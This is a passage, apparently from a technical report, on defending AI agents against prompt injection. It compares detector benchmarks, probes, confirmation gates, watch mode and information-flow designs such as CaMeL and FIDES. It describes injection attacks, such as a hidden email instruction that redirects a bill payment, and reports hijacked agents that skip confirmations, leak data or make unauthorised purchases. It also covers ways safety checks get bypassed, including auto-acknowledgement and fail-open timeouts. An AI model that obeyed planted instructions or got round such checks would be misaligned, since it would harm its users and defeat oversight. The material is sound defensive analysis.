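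The main measure was recall at a 1% false positive rate. An agent reads far more harmless outputs than injected ones, so a detector that finds attacks only at a high false positive rate is of little use. Fixing the rate also allows a fair comparison between detectors with different default thresholds. Even 1% is a lenient limit, since it gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 independent harmless outputs. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to score the detector, which slightly inflates the results.

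The table shows six of the detectors. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which each detector, at its default threshold, flagged at least one output.

| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
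| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

A developer who picked the best detector on BIPIA would get PIGuard, which misses about 98% of the AgentDojo injections. Detectors that did well on one agent benchmark, such as Prismor and Sheltron, didn't always do well on the other either. Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks.

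False alarms were more predictable, since the detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench too (τ = 0.67). But a low false alarm rate on ordinary prose did not mean a low rate on tool outputs. A widely used classifier from ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

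Liu traced these differences to training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, so its 95.1% came from material much like what it was trained on. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. A developer should therefore look for a detector trained on the kind of input it will screen.

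A detector's error rate also depends on how it is set up. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. When Liu labelled the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Giving it the user's request, an undocumented use, raised the rate to 69.7%. The prompted judges made better use of the request and caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, still fewer than the best classifiers caught.

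Apart from PIGuard on its own benchmark, every detector missed most injections that asked for an unrelated task. Those tasks were harmless, so these misses matter less than a missed bank transfer would. Liu's study is also limited because it uses simulated environments and excludes commercial detectors offered only as a service. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attacks will usually lower a detector's recall below the published figure.

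Other studies find that detectors made for one purpose do badly at another. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers built for chatbot safety, on their subset of especially successful attacks. Each lowered the attack success rate only to about 44%, a reduction roughly a third as large as the one from warnings in the agent's prompt. Fomin's results suggest why. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections, and a planted instruction to edit a configuration file doesn't sound harmful in the way a request for a weapon does.

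In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (April 2026), Zhu, Dong and colleagues reported even weaker results. They tested six defences, including a keyword filter and a language model acting as judge, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the three models for which they compared all six defences, neither the filter nor the judge lowered the share of successful hijacks by more than one percentage point, and in most cases the share rose slightly. Without defences, 82% to nearly 100% of hijack attempts on these models succeeded, so the results may not apply to agents with well-trained models.

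### Whether probes do better

Zhu and colleagues had much more success with probes. They trained one for each of nine open models to separate hijacked runs from normal ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the probes caught between 86% and 100% of hijacks. On Qwen3-14B, a probe that read the model's activity as the tool output came in caught 97% of hijacks, while one that read it during the model's next tool call caught 53%.

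These figures come from a favourable test, because the researchers trained and tested on different runs of the same banking tasks, with the same types of attack in both. A 5% false positive rate is also too high for most agents, since it gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 independent checks.

Fomin designed a study to expose this kind of weakness. It combined 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, trained probes on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model achieved 0.996 with ordinary testing and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On one dataset of attacks in tool outputs,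 the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

The probes had partly learned to recognise where the text came from. Fomin trained another simple classifier to identify the dataset behind each sample, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the dataset is often enough to classify the sample. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. Even so, the probe caught 53% of indirect injections from unseen datasets at a false positive rate of 3.7%, while Llama Guard caught 27% at a false positive rate of 3.0%.

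*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) gives the best evidence so far that probes can transfer. It covers eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. Before the model wrote its first word, the probes predicted whether the latest tool output contained an injection, regardless of whether the model then obeyed it. AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 in tests where the attacks, the type of task and the agent's instructions were all new. One probe reached 0.965 on material from two other benchmarks.

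Much of the difference between Dong and colleagues' results and Fomin's may come from what they tested. Dong and colleagues focused on injections and stayed mostly within AgentDojo, while Fomin's datasets mixed injections with jailbreaks and other harmful requests. Dong and colleagues also reported AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, so a high value doesn't guarantee good recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Their probes were still accurate enough to be useful. On Qwen3-8B, showing the agent a short safety reminder only when a probe flagged a likely injection cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the agent completed at least as many harmless tasks as before.

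In that experiment, Qwen3-8B's internal activity contained a clear sign of the injection in many cases where the model obeyed it, so a probe can detect injections that the model fails to resist. Developers who use closed models may be able to get the same benefit by running a probe on an open model. A probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well on records of other models' runs as probes built for those models.

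### Attacks that resemble social engineering

In March 2026, OpenAI said it doubted filters for incoming text because the attacks had changed. Early injections were often blunt commands, such as an instruction to AI agents added to a Wikipedia page. Models learned to ignore these, and attackers turned to social engineering. OpenAI's example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, in which a work email mixed ordinary office chores with a claim that the assistant was authorised to pass on an employee's details. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request.

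Little in such an email is suspicious by itself, since colleagues send each other lists of chores and companies authorise software to handle staff records. The email is an attack because its claims are false, and a filter that has only the email cannot check them. OpenAI therefore likens filtering to lie detection. It recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, as companies do with human staff. For example, a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can issue because the worker will sometimes believe a false story.

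OpenAI gives no detection rates for its claim that filters usually miss these attacks, but the claim is consistent with the finding that text detectors caught almost no attacks that lacked an explicit instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's reasoning also applies to detectors, because a detector that reads only the email must give the same score to a genuine message and a thief's exact copy of it.

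The argument is weaker against detectors that see more than the incoming text. An email may be plausible even when the action it leads to is not. OpenAI's own products use a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation. This check works without determining whether the email was honest.

### Why keep a detector

Detectors remain useful against the attacks they can recognise, and many real attacks are still crude. A good detector of explicit planted instructions raises few false alarms. At its default threshold, the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs in Liu's two agent benchmarks. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught about 61% of the injections in each benchmark.

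A detector can also respond quickly to a new attack, as Operator's did, and a developer can keep it when switching to a different model. Microsoft continually updates its classifier, Prompt Shields, as new techniques appear. It sends the classifier's alerts to the system that companies' security teams use to monitor other threats. One alert may mean little, but staff can compare it with other events to see how far an attack has spread. Microsoft also uses permissions and blocks routes for data theft to contain injections that the classifier misses.

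How much a detector adds to a well-trained model depends on whether the two fail on the same attacks. About 2,100 in a million strong attacks would get past GPT-6 Astra. If a detector caught 60% of attacks regardless of whether they worked on the model, about 840 would still get through. A detector that caught only the blunt attacks the model already resists would stop none of the 2,100. Operator's detector did well by this standard, although on very few cases. It caught the one truly concerning attack that still worked on the trained model, and the one attempt it missed had not worked on Operator.

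## What the application does after an alarm

A detector only produces a score, so the protection it gives depends on what the application does when the score is too high. Published products respond in five ways, and some combine several.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a true alarm prevents | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and ask the user | An interruption, and a delay until the user answers | The attack, if the user recognises it | The user |
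| Warn the model and carry on | A little extra text, and perhaps needless caution | The attack, if the model heeds the warning | The model |
| Withhold the content | The agent works without information it may need | That copy of the attack, whatever the model would have done | The application |
| Refuse the next action | A retry, or an unfinished task if there is no other way | That action, but not a later attempt | The application |
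| End the session | All unfinished work | Every further action in the session | The application |

### Blocking content and actions

Withholding the flagged content is the only response that keeps the attack away from the model, so it works even if the model is easily fooled. Microsoft's Edge browser does this for whole websites. According to Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025), a filter called SmartScreen blocks suspicious sites while Copilot controls the browser, and the agent can't get past the block page.

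Removing flagged content may leave the agent with no sign that anything is missing. If the application silently drops a genuine invoice from a mailbox search, the agent may report that no bill has arrived. A short marker in place of the email would let the agent tell the user that the application held something back.

Microsoft blocks suspicious actions in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes how Microsoft's Defender software inspects each tool call before it runs. If something looks suspicious, Defender blocks the call, alerts the organisation's security staff and tells the user that their message was blocked. The agent also stops processing, so a false alarm stops the user's whole request. The notice may also confuse the user, because the suspect text could be in a document they have never opened.

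In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when this model refuses an action, the application gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach. The agent can then continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. A hijacked agent can also try again, so Anthropic limits the number of refusals in a session. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that the company's browser extension blocks some flagged actions and pauses others for the user's approval.

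### Warning the model

When auto mode's detector flags incoming content, it lets the content through with a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and focus on what the user asked for. Anthropic uses a similar warning when the agent has delegated work to a helper agent that may have been hijacked. The main agent still receives the helper's results, because discarding them would waste all of the helper's work.

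Warnings suit detectors with many false alarms, because a false alarm then does little harm. But the attack remains in the prompt, and the defence depends on the targeted model following the warning. The probe-triggered reminder in Dong and colleagues' experiment worked well, but a few attacks still succeeded. Anthropic therefore also has the second model check the agent's actions, without showing it the content that might have hijacked the agent.

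A warning can also lead the model to involve the user. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes classifiers that scan screenshots and other tool results. When they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. This safeguard also relies on the model, which may not check if it already treats the instruction as genuine.

### Pausing for the user

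A pause, such as the one Operator's detector triggered, doesn't depend on the model. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model, it called this detector the "primary layer of defense". The new model was still susceptible to 20% of the company's injection scenarios, only slightly fewer than the old one.

However, pausing helps only if the user can tell whether the alarm is real. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, a guide to an early developer version of Operator's model, shows that an injection alarm comes with a notice warning of "instructions that may cause your application to perform malicious or unauthorized actions" and requesting an acknowledgement. The notice doesn't identify the suspect passage or the possible harmful action. Microsoft's sample program displays this notice and asks the user whether to proceed. It shows the proposed action only after the user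 agrees, and that action may be just a click at a pair of screen coordinates.

Someone who sees only this notice has to guess whether the alarm is real. They may let a real attack proceed despite the alarm, or lose their work by refusing after a false one. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so approving is usually harmless and people learn to approve.

A more useful notice would name the email or page, show the suspect passage and state what the agent was about to do. If the application splits a document into pieces for a text classifier, it can identify the piece that triggered the alarm, but a classifier that gives one score for a whole screenshot can't locate the problem.

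In its current guidance for developers, OpenAI recommends that the agent stop, tell the user what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed. The recommendation is suggested wording for the agent's instructions, so it works only if the model notices the injection. When a separate detector raises the alarm, the application has to write the notice to the user.

### The same alarm with two responses

Suppose the detector flags the thief's email, with its hidden instructions, while the mailbox assistant is looking for the electricity bill.

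If the application pauses, no payment can happen until the user responds, so if they are on a flight, the bill goes unpaid until they land. If the notice is generic, the user may check their mailbox and find five ordinary-looking emails, because the hidden text doesn't show on the screen. They could easily conclude that the alarm was false and let the assistant continue. If the notice names the email and shows the hidden text, they can tell the assistant to ignore that text and pay the real bill.

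If the application adds a warning instead, the assistant continues without waiting for the user. A well-trained model will probably ignore the thief's instructions and pay the right account. If it follows them despite the warning, the user may not find out until the payment appears on a bank statement.

If the detector wrongly flags the genuine invoice, the pause makes the user answer one unnecessary question. The warning may do no harm, but an overcautious model could refuse to use the invoice's account number and leave the bill unpaid.

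An application can combine the two responses by warning the model straight away and pausing only before a payment. The user then isn't interrupted if the assistant was only reading. For confirmations in general, OpenAI's *Computer use* similarly recommends letting the agent do as much safe work as it can, then pausing just before an action that creates a risk outside the application.

### Watch mode

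An application can also pause the agent without an alarm. On sensitive sites such as email, OpenAI's Operator had a watch mode that required the user to supervise. It paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. OpenAI later used watch mode in its Atlas browser, where the agent warns the user that a site is sensitive and works only while its tab is active.

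Unlike an injection alarm, watch mode depends only on which site the agent is using, so it applies even when a detector would miss the attack. It also covered the one truly concerning attack that still worked on Operator's trained model. However, the user has to stay for every task on sites that OpenAI has classed as sensitive, although nothing goes wrong in the great majority of them. Watch mode gives no protection on other sites.

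In watch mode, the application can check that a tab is active, but not that the user is paying attention. Even a user who is watching closely can't see invisible instructions, so they have to recognise the harmful action itself and stop it in time. The application doesn't ask them to approve anything, and an agent can send an email faster than most people can react.

### Safety checks for developers

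In March 2025 OpenAI made Operator's model available to developers, along with versions of its injection and sensitive-site checks. The developer's application runs the browser in this arrangement, so OpenAI can raise an alarm but only the application can stop an action. Microsoft, which offered the same model through its Azure cloud service, describes three checks:

- whether the screenshot contains malicious instructions
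- whether the current site is irrelevant to the conversation
- whether the current site is sensitive.

The last two work only if the application sends the address of the current page. When a check finds a problem, the model's next proposed action arrives with a "pending safety check". The model has already read the screen by then, so the application can hold back the action but not the content. The application must acknowledge the check to continue. Microsoft tells developers to hand control to the end user in all three cases. For sensitive sites, developers also have to build their own watch mode, for example by measuring whether the user is active on the site.

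The interface can't distinguish an acknowledgement sent by a person from one sent by a line of code. Steel, which provides browsers for agents, published a starter program that acknowledges every check automatically by default. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* warns developers to change this setting before using the program in a real product. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had encountered the checks as error messages asked how to make the model ignore them.

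OpenAI now tells developers to use the preview version only for maintaining older products, but its replacement still issues pending safety checks. OpenAI's current guide includes a sample program for GPT-6.2 Sol that stops when it receives one of these checks. OpenAI tells developers to add a human approval step only if their application can handle it. This default is safer than Steel's because the agent stops if the developer does nothing, rather than continuing unprotected.

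Other changes have made the pause harder to build. The preview version proposed one action at a time, while the current one can propose several together. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. If the user declines, the application has to report which actions ran and which didn't before the model continues.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a different method, in which the model writes a script and the application runs it. OpenAI's sample loop for this method has no step for handling safety checks. Because a single script can perform many actions, the developer has to build permission checks into the functions the script uses. OpenAI's example asks the user to approve every script, but OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and says real products need rules for specific actions.

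### When nobody is there to answer

If an agent working overnight pauses to ask for confirmation, nobody is there to respond. The developer has to decide in advance whether the agent should fail closed, which means stopping and losing the unfinished work, or fail open, which means carrying on without the protection. The same choice arises when a detector returns no result because it is too slow or has broken down.

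Products differ in how they handle the absence of a user. Claude Code normally turns to the user after too many refusals, but it ends the process if it is running without an interface. For its computer-use tool, Anthropic lets developers ask to have the injection classifiers turned off, and gives products with no human in the loop as an example of where the classifiers may not be suitable.

Organisations can connect their own detector to Copilot Studio, which fails open by default. If no verdict arrives within one second, the tool call goes ahead, according to Microsoft, unless administrators have chosen to block it. For agents that must stay within a written scope of permitted targets and actions, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

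A one-second limit is short for a detector that uses a prompted language model. OpenAI's check on tool calls would exceed it more than half the time, even with the fastest model the company tested. With Copilot Studio's default setting, most tool calls would run unchecked, and the user would see nothing unusual. A developer whose application fails open should at least record how often calls run unchecked.

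Failing closed can also block legitimate work. If every alarm ended the session, false alarms at Operator's rate would stop about half of harmless tasks that involve 200 screens, assuming the false alarms are independent.

A rough calculation helps in deciding whether to stop the task. Suppose 3% of alarms are real, a successful attack costs $2,000, and attacks succeed 20% of the time, close to the average that Nguyen and colleagues found for undefended agents. The expected cost of ignoring an alarm is then 0.03 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $12, so stopping is worthwhile only if the lost work is worth less than that. At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, the expected cost drops to about 13 cents. The true cost could be much higher, because an attacker who has rehearsed against that agent would succeed far more often.

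A missing verdict is much weaker evidence of an attack than an alarm. If one screen in 10,000 is hostile, letting an unchecked action through costs about 4 cents on average, even with the weaker model. At that cost, Microsoft's default is reasonable if timeouts are occasional and random. It is much riskier if an attacker can cause them, because the detector would then be unavailable during an attack.

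After an alarm, the mailbox assistant could hold the electricity payment, finish sorting the rest of the mail and ask about the payment in the morning, rather than stop everything or ignore the alarm. A false alarm would then delay one bill by a few hours, and the hold would still keep the money from a thief if the alarm was real. The application would need to save the pending payment and check that it was still correct before sending it. If the bill was due at midnight, the developer would still have to choose between a late fee and an unprotected payment.

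## Deciding which actions need confirmation

A confirmation gate makes an action wait for the user's approval whether or not a detector has raised an alarm, so it can stop attacks that detectors miss, as well as the agent's own mistakes. But every request interrupts the user, so the developer has to decide which actions are worth asking about and what triggers the request. The trigger can be the model's judgment, a fixed rule in the application, or a record of where the data behind the action came from.

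### Sorting actions by severity and reversibility

Whether an action needs confirmation usually depends on how much harm a wrong action could do and how easily someone could undo it. OpenAI based Operator's rules on both. If a user wanted new shoes, Operator could search for them and go to the checkout page by itself, but it was supposed to ask before completing the purchase. It was also supposed to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse some tasks, such as trading stocks, because it considered them too risky even with approval.

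A developer could write a similar policy for the mailbox assistant.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the user undo it? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Little | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Archive a newsletter | Little | Yes, in seconds | Allow |
| Delete every message from one sender | Possibly serious | Only while the mail service keeps deleted messages | Confirm |
| Pay a bill | Serious | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Confirm |
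| Send a contract to an outside address | Serious | No | Confirm |
| Empty the savings account | Very serious | Rarely | Forbid |

OpenAI ran a version of Operator with no safeguards on 100 typical requests, such as purchases and email management, to find out how often it made mistakes without an attacker. It made 13 errors, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

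OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about. That is a lot to expect of people approving routine requests.

Sorting actions by type isn't enough to decide which ones need confirmation, because a mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it in time. Setting a medication reminder looks harmless, and correcting one takes seconds, but a user who doesn't notice the wrong date may miss a dose.

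Developers also shouldn't rely on the agent to undo its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to reverse its own changes after a long job without altering the user's. GPT-5.5 did this perfectly 52% of the time, up from 18% for GPT-5.4. Backups and version histories outside the agent's control are more dependable.

Disclosing data can't be undone, unlike deleting a file that has a backup. Once a stranger has read a confidential contract, deleting the email that carried it doesn't help. Agents can also disclose data without sending a message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a website receives the full address of any page someone requests and commonly logs it. If an attacker gets the agent to request an address containing private data, the data enters the attacker's log as soon as the request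 arrives. A policy that allows every page request on the assumption that reading changes nothing would allow this disclosure.

In borderline cases, a rough estimate can show whether a confirmation request is worthwhile. Suppose 1% of the assistant's payments are wrong, a wrong payment costs $200 on average, and users catch 80% of the wrong payments they are asked about. Asking then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 = $1.60 per payment. If answering takes ten seconds of the user's time, worth about 10 cents, the request is well worth making. Asking before archiving a newsletter is not worthwhile if the assistant archives the wrong one 1% of the time and the user needs a minute to find it again. At the same 80% catch rate, asking saves about half a second per newsletter but takes the user ten seconds to answer.

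Forbidding an action is the restriction that prevents the most legitimate tasks. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions, so a user could not have relied on it to pay an electricity bill through a bank's website. A prohibition that depends on the model's training is also incomplete. Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks in a synthetic test. OpenAI later reported that ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. A developer who needs to rule out an action entirely should withhold the tool that performs it.

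### When the model decides to ask

OpenAI trains its models to ask for approval according to a confirmation policy in the system message. A platform-wide policy covers high-risk actions, and developers can adjust a second policy for their own products. If OpenAI finds a problem with the platform-wide policy, it can update it quickly because changing the text doesn't require retraining.

A model can also consider what an action means. In a browser, ordinary code may receive only the screen coordinates of a click, which makes a click on "next page" hard to distinguish from a click on "place order". A model that has read the screen can tell them apart and request confirmation only for the order.

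The table shows how often OpenAI's models asked when they should have. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Date | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (4o) | January 2025 | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
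| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Operator's figure is an average over 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, so it failed to ask for confirmation in roughly 50 of them. OpenAI considers ChatGPT agent's 91% an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were scoring errors. The same system card gives 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, whereas OpenAI had earlier published 92% and 94%, so differences of a point or two mean little. The 2026 tests may also differ from those of 2025. Still, the general score didn't clearly improve over these 18 months, while the scores for payments and important messages stayed at 98% or higher.

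If an assistant asks for confirmation 93% of the time it should, and takes ten actions a day that need it, it would fail to ask about five times a week. Most of those actions would be correct, but the user would have no chance to stop the ones that weren't. The tests also don't penalise unnecessary requests, so a model that asked before every click would score 100% even though it would be too tedious to use.

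A more serious weakness is that the attacker is trying to control the same model that decides whether to request confirmation. If a planted message leads the mailbox assistant to treat a payment as already approved by the user, the assistant has no reason to request confirmation. Recall measured during ordinary work provides little evidence of how the assistant would perform under such an attack.

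At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate, 2,100 of a million strong attacks would get past the model. If a hijacked model still asked for confirmation 93% of the time, users would have a chance to refuse about 1,950 of those attacks, and about 150 would go ahead without a request. If hijacked models never asked, all 2,100 would go ahead. A gate outside the model avoids this problem because the attacker can't disable it by misleading the model.

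OpenAI also tested how much the confirmation policy changes models' behaviour, using simulated workplace applications for email, messaging, sales and project management. The instructions were ambiguous, some resources looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe solution. The policy cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs that ended in an unsafe outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so Sol with the policy still did worse than Astra without it.

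The policy helped much more with purchases than with disclosures. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while its rate of data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra's leak rate didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The policy probably helped less with leaks because an agent can disclose private data in an otherwise routine message or form, whereas a purchase has an obvious final step at which to ask for confirmation. Leaks also can't be undone. OpenAI was more optimistic in 2025, when it wrote that confirmations reduced most of the risk of the o3 version of Operator leaking private data.

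### Confirmation rules for always-on agents

Asking for confirmation is harder when an agent works while the user is away. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced always-on agents of this kind in September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message or Slack. Users can set their own preferences through Custom Rules, described in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and a separate check runs before dots act.

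OpenAI wrote a confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority among the model's instructions than the equivalent policy has in Codex. It also restricts contact with agents outside the dots system unless the user asks for it. On a harder version of the workplace tests, dots had a severe misalignment rate of 0.84%, slightly lower than the same model's rate in Codex.

OpenAI changed the policy after testers tried to hijack dots, often by posing as co-workers or online services. Hidden instructions and malicious attachments mostly failed, but the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for confirmation. The revised policy fixed these problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including ones where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. The attacks that still worked usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive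 user instructions or advanced techniques across several channels.

OpenAI also tested dots against email attacks from an internal version of GPT-Red that knew the full confirmation policy. In 100 runs, dots received 16,600 attack emails and 33,400 harmless ones, and no attack succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, dots commonly held back risky actions and notified or asked the user. GPT-Red then refined one email at a time, using the responses and tool calls from earlier attempts, but none of its 2,638 attempts worked.

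These results suggest that a well-trained model usually keeps asking for confirmation under attack, which weakens but doesn't remove the objection to model-triggered gates. The 2,638 attempts came from only 100 chains of related emails, so the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3% per chain. Because OpenAI also used GPT-Red in Astra's training, a different attacker might succeed more often.

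Long-running agents also have to detect when an approval no longer applies. OpenAI tested this with 49 tasks in which the user's permission or the scope of the work changed partway through. Dots passed 45, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. They had more trouble inferring unstated limits. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, 19.7% did. None of the violations was severe. An application could reduce this risk by attaching each approval to one task and deleting it when the task ends, so that the model doesn't have to track which permissions are still valid.

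### Gates in application code

Application code can require approval for certain tools regardless of the model's output. When the mailbox assistant requests a payment, the application holds the request, shows the user the payee and amount, and contacts the bank only after the user approves. A hijacked model can still request a payment, but it can't bypass the confirmation gate unless it has another way to reach the bank.

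In the Visual Studio Code editor, GitHub Copilot Chat runs read-only tool calls automatically and asks the user to approve the rest (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). OpenAI's payment service for dots has a stricter gate. Dots pay with tokens, without access to the user's card details, and each purchase requires a Face ID check (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). If a dot mistakenly treats a purchase as approved, it still can't pass the Face ID check itself.

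However, a fixed rule ignores context. If the user tells the assistant to pay exactly $80 to the electricity company's saved account, the application still asks for confirmation, although this adds little. Frequent such requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive because they are asked to approve too many actions.

Code gates work best for tools with one clear purpose. A rule for a "pay bill" tool is easier to write than one for a "click" tool, which can do almost anything. In a test on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, Kolluri and colleagues required approval for every click, keystroke and page change that might matter. The agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, but it needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and site. Most of those requests were for steps the user had obviously asked for. A developer can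 avoid many of them by giving the agent separate tools for commenting and voting, each with its own rule.

Lists of tools also go out of date. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to classify it, the safer default is to ask for confirmation, because the developer will soon notice an unnecessary request but might not notice a missing one until something goes wrong.

### Tracking where the data came from

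A third kind of gate tracks the origin of the data behind each action. It requires confirmation when untrusted content has influenced an action with real consequences, or when private data is about to reach someone who shouldn't have it. Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control, and the idea dates from the 1970s.

The application labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a model combines several pieces, the result gets the most restrictive labels of its inputs. A summary of one trusted note and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it.

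In the mailbox example, the process could work like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill. The application labels this request trusted.
2. The model that plans the work requests a mailbox search. The application runs it without asking, because searching the user's own mailbox changes nothing and sends nothing out.
3. The application labels the five emails untrusted, since strangers could have written them. It stores each one in a variable and gives the planning model only the variables' names.
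4. The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, find the electricity invoice and extract the amount and account number. These values come from untrusted text, so they are untrusted too. The application stores them in variables as well.
5. The planning model requests a payment using those variables. The user made the decision to pay, but the account number came from an email. The rule for payments requires a trusted account number, so the gate opens and the user sees the payee and the amount.

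The thief's hidden instructions could still fool the second model into returning the wrong account number, and the user would then have to spot the wrong payee. But the instructions couldn't make the assistant do anything else, such as forward the user's private mail, because only the second model reads them and it has no tools. If the user had named a saved payee and an amount, every value would have been trusted and the payment would have gone through without a confirmation request.

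The gate also opens for a genuine supplier who has changed banks, and the user can then call the supplier to check.

*Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL, a well-known system of this type. CaMeL's planner writes a program from the user's request, and an isolated model handles untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues explain that the plan can't depend on what the tools return while the agent is working. CaMeL could therefore look up an amount and pay it, but it couldn't carry out an emailed to-do list, because it would have to read the list before planning the work.

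FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design, lets the planning model read untrusted text when it needs to. From then on, the application treats the model's decisions as untrusted and requires approval for every consequential action. A harmless email with ten chores would produce ten approval requests.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built an agent called Prudentia that tries to avoid such requests. It works on top of FIDES and adds three things:

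- The planning model knows the labels on its data and the rule for each tool, so it can look for a way to do the job that needs no approval.
- Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.
- It can ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted text. If the user agrees, the application relabels the text as trusted and later actions need no separate approval.

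A user who vouches for the email with ten chores answers one request instead of ten, but approves everything in the email before seeing what the agent will do with it. One careless approval could therefore allow ten harmful actions. The user would also unknowingly vouch for any text that is invisible on screen, unless the application displays or removes it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar one-time approval for releasing private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

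### OpenAI's check on links

Tracking every piece of data takes a lot of engineering, but an application can use the same idea to address a single risk. OpenAI's Safe Url uses it to address the risk of data leaving the conversation.

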